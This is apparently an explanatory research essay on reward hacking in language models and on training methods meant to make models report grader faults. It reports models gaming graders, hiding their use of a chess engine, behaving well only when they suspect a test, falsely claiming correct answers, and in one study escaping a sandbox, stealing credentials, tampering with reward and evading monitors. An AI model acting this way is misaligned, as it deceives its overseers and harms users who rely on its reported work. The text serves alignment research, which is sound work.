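| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards task completion | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
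| Late | 87% | 9% |

In each case the documents gave OpenAI's leadership the opposite preference. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late one. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run only unit tests, and then made the promise and broke it. A second evaluation, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

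This experiment shows that declining depends on what the model thinks the grader wants. The late checkpoint usually kept its word when it thought the grader wanted honesty, so it would have seemed fairly trustworthy in tests where it held that belief. It would do badly in the running example, because a reward-seeker that learns faulty answers score 5 has a reason to give them. Getting better at noticing faults therefore makes a reward-seeker more dangerous.

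Training a model to hack seems to make it shift further toward the grader's preference. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained two open models that learned to pass coding tasks by rewriting the tests. On comprehensions, the average shift was 86 percentage points for the hacking version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

The evidence about growth during training comes from one run of one model family, mostly on short tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents could also change a model in unintended ways, though it is hard to see how that would explain a rise specific to the grader. Højmark and colleagues checked several alternative explanations, including longer reasoning and better recall of the documents, and found none that fitted.

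### The newest rates

The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often agents built on 20 models cheat at ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) also reports results for several models that aren't on the tracker's front page.

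| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between models mean little. The large differences are real. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which fits AISI's view that training methods matter more than raw capability (the next section covers training that changes these rates). Comparing these rates with GPT-5's 76% on ImpossibleBench doesn't show progress, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating are different. Gray Swan also counts crossing a boundary the agent should have respected as cheating. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large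 file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report.

These rates measure whether models decline to cheat, and a low rate can have more than one cause. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 recognized a stated conflict between users and a grader as a test, then sided with the users. A reward-seeker that suspects it is being tested for cheating will behave well during the test. The tracker's averages can't distinguish such a model from one that would behave the same way unobserved.

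### When the rule is unclear

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o3 often hacked the game unprompted, while older models did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

*Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a more recent version of the chess experiment with GPT-6 Astra. The prompt said that the test measured "your ability to play chess" and that only a win would score. Astra could access Stockfish, a strong chess engine. It used Stockfish in all 20 games, won 19, drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final output.

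Hoang wondered whether a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability. When Hoang added a short file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, the model no longer used the engine in any of five games. Hoang then tried 41 wordings to find a minimal change and tested the five most promising in ten new games each. None of the wordings forbade the engine, but replacing "ability" with "own reasoning" reduced its use to one game in ten. With a definition that said only "Your own knowledge", the model used the engine in three games in ten.

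The change lowered Astra's score. In the ten games with "own reasoning", it played for itself in nine and lost all nine. A policy that was only maximizing its score would have kept using the engine, unless it expected the grader to check. At least some of the original behaviour therefore looks like a different reading of the task rather than deliberate exploitation. That explanation doesn't fit o3's answers to METR, in which it said that its plan went against the user's intention.

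A commenter on Hoang's post objected that the experiment offers little comfort in practice, because a researcher can try every phrasing and see which one works, while a user has to know before asking that the model will do what they meant. Both points can be right, since an ambiguous prompt is poor evidence about a model's motives, but a model that interprets it in whichever way raises its score is still a risk to the user.

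The ambiguity also doesn't fully explain why Astra didn't mention using Stockfish. The prompt never asked how it had played, so if it thought the engine was allowed, it had no special reason to bring it up. But anyone who took the 19 wins as a measure of Astra's own chess ability would have been badly misled, and one sentence about Stockfish would have prevented that.

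## Training a policy to report the fault

GPT-6 Astra lost no reward by not mentioning Stockfish in its final output, because the grader rewarded only wins. Designers can change that by rewarding reports. Training reinforces whatever behaviour gets the most reward on average, so a report has to get more reward than the exploit it describes.

### What a report has to earn

Suppose a test suite accepts a wrong program, and passing earns a reward of 1. The policy can instead report that the tests are faulty. A judge accepts 90% of such reports, and the policy gets 1.1 for an accepted report and −0.5 for a rejected one. A monitor catches 5% of exploits, and a caught exploit earns −1. The average rewards are then

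reporting: 0.9 × 1.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.94

exploiting: 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90.

Reporting earns slightly more than exploiting. Reporting would earn 0.89 if the judge accepted only 87% of correct reports, and exploiting would earn 0.96 if the monitor caught only 2% of exploits.

The policy doesn't have to reason through any of this, because training reinforces whichever of its sampled responses earn more reward. For the same reason, the bonus has no effect on a policy that never reports. Once a policy reports occasionally, a small bonus may be enough, because the standard version of GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If seven of eight responses are undetected exploits that earn 1 and the eighth is an accepted report, the report is reinforced equally whether it earns 1.1 or 2.

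A bonus of 0.1 helps little when the grader's scores can go much higher. In the running example, a faulty answer scores 5, so exploiting would earn 4.70 on average, and the monitor would have to catch more than two thirds of exploits before reporting earned more. The designers could instead set the reward for an accepted report 10% above the exploit's score. An accepted report would then earn 5.5, and reporting would average 4.90, again more than exploiting.

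Large rewards for reporting also encourage false reports. Let f be the probability that the judge accepts a report about a task that is in fact sound. With the original rewards, a false report earns 1.6f − 0.5 on average. A policy that can't solve the task earns nothing by trying, so it gains from a false report if f is above about 31%. If accepted reports earned 5.5, that threshold would fall to about 8%. With the original rewards, a policy that solves the task 95% of the time gains from a false report only if f is above about 91%. False reports are therefore most tempting on hard tasks, which is also where Lyu and colleagues saw loopholes take over.

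### Who checks the report

The judge of the reports is also a grader, so it can be confidently wrong too. Suppose the annotators who trained the running example's grader to reward faulty answers also judge the reports. They would reject correct reports, each rejection would lower the policy's reward by 0.5, and training would teach the policy to stop reporting. Adding another judge to check the annotators doesn't solve the problem, because that judge could be wrong too. The regress ends only if a report is easier to check than the answer it concerns and the judge has knowledge the grader lacks.

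One untested proposal is meant to make reports easy to check. The reward is slightly higher for an accepted report than for a pass, but the policy has to explain how the exploit works and submit two short answers as proof. The answers differ by only a few lines and both should obviously fail, but one passes because it contains the exploit. Several language models with different prompts act as judges. They confirm that both answers are bad and that the difference between them matches the explanation, which they can do without solving the task. A person then confirms the reports they accept. If the demonstration fails, a model trained to hack gets the report and tries to make the exploit work.

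The designers also mix in two kinds of task. Some are tasks they firmly believe to be secure, and they penalize the policy for over-reporting if it reports one. Others contain a known exploit. If the policy passes one of these, a judge or an automatic test checks whether it used the exploit, and the designers penalize it heavily if it did. Both kinds should include very hard tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) plants detectable opportunities for reward hacking in an agent's environment to measure hacking, but similar environments could serve as the tasks with known exploits.

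An occasional mistaken report need not reduce the policy's reward. After a report, the policy gets the same task again without the option of reporting, and the judges compare its next answer with what it reported. If the policy uses the exploit it described, the judges penalize it, and if the exploit works, they also learn that the report was right. Once a person has confirmed a fault, the developers repair or withdraw the task and look for the same fault elsewhere. If training has already rewarded the exploit many times, they may have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

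Developers could use a policy's help in finding faults in its training environment. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a developer's report on a language model, describes a fault that is easy to overlook. When developers prepare a software repair task, they may build the project with the correct repair already applied, and the build can leave behind files that reveal the solution. A policy working on the task may well find those files before any person does.

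The paired answers prove a fault only if the judge can see that both are bad. The method therefore suits leaked solutions and incomplete tests, but not the annotators in the running example, who would see nothing wrong with either of two faulty answers. The proposal would also train the policy to search for exploits, which could make it better at hacking its reward.

### When honesty costs reward

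IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes an experiment called audited self-grading, in which models produced answers and then stated whether those answers were correct. When audits were infrequent, the models learned to claim that every answer was correct.

Suppose a claim of success earns 1, a claim that an audit proves false earns −1, and an admission of failure earns 0. False claims then earn more on average than admissions unless audits cover at least half the answers. With a penalty of −9, auditing 10% would be enough. Rare audits can therefore work, but only with large penalties, which an auditor's mistake would also impose on a policy that honestly believed its answer was right.

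In another of the IBM experiments, models learned to behave safely when a prompt had the style of a safety test and unsafely when it didn't. Similarly, if planted faulty tasks look different from ordinary ones, a policy could learn to report faults only in the planted tasks.

Honesty can also reduce reward when there are no audits. In one word game, a model had to connect words through common phrases, such as "rock" to "dice" through "rock and roll" and "roll the dice", and then criticize its own work. The language model that graded the result also read the criticism. Pointing out a weak connection could lead the grader to reject it, so the model had an incentive to state confidently that everything was fine.

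OpenAI's *confessions*, introduced in December 2025, avoid this by separating the two rewards. The model gives its answer and then an account of whether it behaved as it should have. The reward for the account doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so admitting an exploit doesn't reduce the reward the exploit earned. If the account earns 1 when its judge agrees with it and 0 otherwise, admitting an exploit has a higher expected reward than denying it whenever the judge is more likely than not to recognize the exploit.

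Separating the rewards means the policy loses little by being honest, but the exploit still earns as much reward as before. In the running example, the policy would keep giving faulty answers and say so each time. The designers could use those confessions to repair the grader, but not to lower the reward for the confessed answers, because that would join the two rewards again and let the policy earn more by staying silent.

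### Teaching the admission first

In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin, Arditi and colleagues tried training a policy to admit to exploits before it had learned any. They call the method verbalization fine-tuning (VFT). They used Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, and multiple-choice questions containing a cue that pointed to a wrong answer. One cue was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. Another was a line of metadata that seemed to leak the answer.

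The researchers first collected cases in which a cue had changed the model's answer without the model mentioning it. For each case, they took the reasoning the model had written without the cue and had Claude 4 Sonnet edit it to openly attribute the new answer to the cue. They fine-tuned the model on these edited examples, using only two of the seven cues. They then trained it by reinforcement learning with a faulty grader. For 90% of the questions, the grader rewarded the wrong answer that the cue pointed to. The rest had no cue, and for these it rewarded the right answer.

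For comparison, they trained one model with no preparation and another that had first learned to ignore cues. The table covers the five cues that the preparation hadn't included. An undetected hack is an answer that follows the cue without admitting it.

| Preparation | Admissions before reinforcement learning | Admissions after | Undetected hacks after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
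| Learning to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

Before reinforcement learning, the model that had learned to ignore cues had the lowest rate of undetected hacks, at 2.5% of its answers against 6% for VFT. After training on the faulty reward, all three models followed the cues at least 99% of the time. The reward did not penalize admitting to the use of a cue, because the grader looked only at the final answer. Turpin and colleagues suggest that a model that already mentions cues learns the exploit more easily by reasoning about it openly than by hiding it.

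False admissions weren't penalized either, and they increased. Balanced accuracy averages the share of influenced answers that the model admitted to and the share of uninfluenced answers for which it rightly made no admission. Guessing gives 50%. The VFT model scored 68% before reinforcement learning, peaked at 77% during it and fell to 57% as the model began making admissions almost every time. The admissions also became less useful. Early ones often named both the answer that the evidence supported and the one that the cue suggested, while later ones mostly said only that there was a hint.

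A 94% admission rate is excellent for finding a fault but less useful for screening individual answers. Suppose a policy in the running example always gives faulty answers and admits 94% of them, and the designers replace each admitted answer with a fresh sample from the reference policy. The average true reward is 0.94 × 0.43 − 0.06 × 10, or about −0.2, which is worse than never training the policy. During training, though, a single confirmed admission can lead to a repair. Even a policy that admitted 10% of its exploits would have an 88% chance of admitting at least one of the first 20, if admissions were independent.

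Turpin and colleagues warn against penalizing answers because of what the reasoning admits, since earlier research found that enough of this pressure teaches models to hide their hacks. They also see a risk in VFT itself. These exploits were simple enough to carry out without reasoning, but on harder tasks, a model used to discussing exploits might discover some it would otherwise have missed.

### Penalties, screening and permission

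Most training against reward hacking relies on a monitor instead of teaching the policy to report the fault. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares three approaches on Qwen3-4B, another small model. In its coding environment, a function called run_tests() checked each solution, but the model could replace the tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the name without pointing out the loophole. Before training, the model tried this in 0.09% of its answers. It usually discovered the trick after 80 to 100 training steps, and by step 200 it hacked 79% of the time. In another 14% of cases, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct.

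The researchers tried *penalties*, which lower the reward of every response the monitor flags, and *screening*, which leaves flagged responses out of the training update. With a perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about zero with penalties and 0.9% with screening. Surprisingly, screening didn't eliminate hacking, probably because correct solutions that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data, so the model kept practising the trick.

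Perfect monitors don't exist outside experiments, so the results from flawed ones are more useful. A probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations) was right about 80% of the time during training, yet penalties based on it kept hacking at zero. With a perfect monitor that the researchers had degraded to 90% accuracy, hacking averaged 15% because one run went badly wrong. A language model judge was right only about half the time. It caught 85% to 95% of the hacks but also flagged many answers that weren't hacks. Penalties based on the judge still gave some protection, but they considerably reduced coding ability. Screening with it failed in two runs out of three.

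The monitor's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of whether an exploit will take over, as with the judges that Lyu and colleagues tested. Which hacks the monitor misses seems to matter more, though three runs per setting is too few to be sure. In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitor's accuracy fell by about 16 points between the start and the end, and the model may have been learning to evade it.

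The third approach, *inoculation prompting*, needs no monitor. Researchers train the model with an instruction that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, then test it without that instruction. In this environment, the method worked in some runs, but in others the model learned to hack almost completely. The prompt that was best at preventing hacking also lowered coding performance the most. Inoculation was the weakest of the three approaches at stopping hacking, though its main purpose is to limit what else a model learns from hacking.

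### What else a model learns from exploiting its grader

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to hack its training tasks also misbehaved in other ways. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment, probably to avoid being detected itself. After training on human feedback, the model seemed well behaved in conversation but remained misaligned when programming.

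The usual explanation is that cheating goes together with other kinds of dishonesty in the text that models learn from, so training that makes cheating more likely makes the other kinds more likely too. If this is right, how a policy responds to a faulty grader affects its behavior far beyond the tasks with the fault.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) tested this in a larger experiment, under conditions closer to real training. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's production environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. It also tampered with its own reward function and tried to get around safety monitoring. The training very likely caused this behavior, since the checkpoint it started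 from never made an unauthorized attack.

This model looked aligned wherever there was no obvious grader to satisfy, and Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. It fits the previous section's description of reward-seeking better than the description of a generally malicious model. The 2025 model did commit sabotage, so the two experiments differ on how far the damage spreads. Both suggest ordinary alignment tests can miss the damage.

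Teaching a model that gaming a grader is wrong may not stop it from later learning to do so. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a short constitution with a rule against gaming evaluations, then trained it in coding environments that rewarded hacking. Without the constitution, the same training raised the hacking rate from 3% to 38% on the competition problems from ImpossibleBench. The models with the constitution also learned to hack, and monitors caught a smaller share of their hacks. Continuing to reward the models for following the constitution during this training didn't reduce hacking.

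A parallel experiment suggests that such rules may fail because a policy can reason that they don't apply, and then it has no fault to report. Training in that experiment rewarded harmful answers to requests rewritten as mathematics problems. In 92% of their harmful answers, the models with a constitution reasoned that the rules didn't apply, compared with 34% for the original model.

Inoculation prompting instead removes the conflict between the instructions and the reward. Nevan Wichers and colleagues, working in an Anthropic fellowship programme, tested it with supervised fine-tuning on examples of bad behaviour. For instance, to keep a model from learning to cheat on tests, they instructed it in the training prompts to hard-code the solution. In four settings, the method reduced the unwanted behaviour without much loss of the abilities they wanted to teach.

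The effect can be selective. If every training response is in Spanish and in capital letters, a model normally learns both habits. If the training prompts also say "You always speak in Spanish", the model learns to write in capitals but still answers in English. The instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. Similarly, a model that hacks because its prompt asked it to is following instructions, so training strengthens obedience rather than cheating. Estimates of how much such prompts reduce the misalignment learned from reward hacking range from about 75% to 90%.

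*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the main results in a simple open environment. Reward hacking increased misalignment, while inoculation prompting and training in environments without the loophole reduced it. The study also tried to change the model's beliefs in advance by fine-tuning it on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. Tests suggested that the model had absorbed the idea, but hacking still made it more misaligned. Permission apparently reduces misalignment only if it is in the prompt when the model hacks.

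One known weakness of inoculation is that it can bring on the unwanted behaviour sooner. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning with an inoculating prompt began giving risky advice earlier. The exposure rule of Lyu and colleagues would predict this, because inviting the starting policy to exploit makes it produce exploits more often. Chance also had a large effect, as runs that differed only in their random seed began to misbehave several hundred steps apart, and some never did.

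The behaviour may also come back when a later prompt resembles the training instruction, which then works as a backdoor trigger. And a model can lose traits its designers wanted to keep. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a more selective version of the method to deal with both problems.

If the training prompt explicitly asks the policy to look for faults and report them, the request accounts for the reports, just as the instruction accounted for the Spanish. The policy might then learn less about reporting faults when nobody has asked. A weaker habit of hunting for exploits would be welcome, but the policy should still learn to mention the ones it finds. Nobody has tested the proposal for rewarding reports, so it isn't clear how large this effect would be.

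### Unfamiliar faults and unseen ones

In Turpin and colleagues' experiments, admissions carried over to new cues, though less well as the cues got further from the training. After reinforcement learning, undetected hacks made up 0.3% of answers for the two cues used in VFT and 6% for the five that appeared only in the reinforcement stage. In a separate run, they made up 15% of answers for three cues that appeared in neither stage, compared with 63% without VFT. However, all seven cues were hints about the answer to a multiple-choice question. Noticing a faulty test suite or a biased reward model is a very different task, and the researchers expect VFT to struggle with complex or unusual exploits.

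A policy also has to find a fault before it can report it. In *Investigating reward hacking*, the open AI research group EleutherAI fine-tuned two open models on examples of exploits and then tested them on 13 new types. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. When it didn't, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited the fault in about a quarter of cases and Qwen 3 32B in fewer than 5%. To report faults well, a policy would need to be able to find exploits without being inclined to use them.

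A policy that spots 35% of exploits on average might have a 35% chance of spotting each one on every attempt, in which case ten independent attempts would find nearly 99% of them. Or it might always spot the same 35% and never the others, in which case ten attempts would find no more than one attempt does. Training produces many responses to each task, which helps a great deal in the first case and not at all in the second. The same applies to the policy above that admits 10% of its exploits.

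A separate search can find some faults that the policy misses. Adversarial screening of MiMo's training environments found many exploits that its developers hadn't seen during training and that their existing clean-up procedures didn't cover. A policy's failure to report a fault is therefore weak evidence that the task is sound.

A policy may also find some influences on its behavior hard to put into words. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* reports this difficulty for two fairly small models, and larger reasoning models may do better. The cues in Turpin and colleagues' experiment were in the prompt, so the model could point to them, but a policy that gradually picks up a preference for longer answers or apologies from a reward model has no comparable cue to point to.

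The hardest case is a policy that shares the grader's mistake. Suppose the policy in the running example learned from the same annotators as the grader and also values faulty answers at 5. It gives those answers without detecting a fault, so it files no report, and if the designers ask for a confession, it honestly lists no problem. Raising the reward for reports or improving the judge wouldn't help, because there would be no report to judge. Finding the fault takes an audit by someone who doesn't share the mistake.
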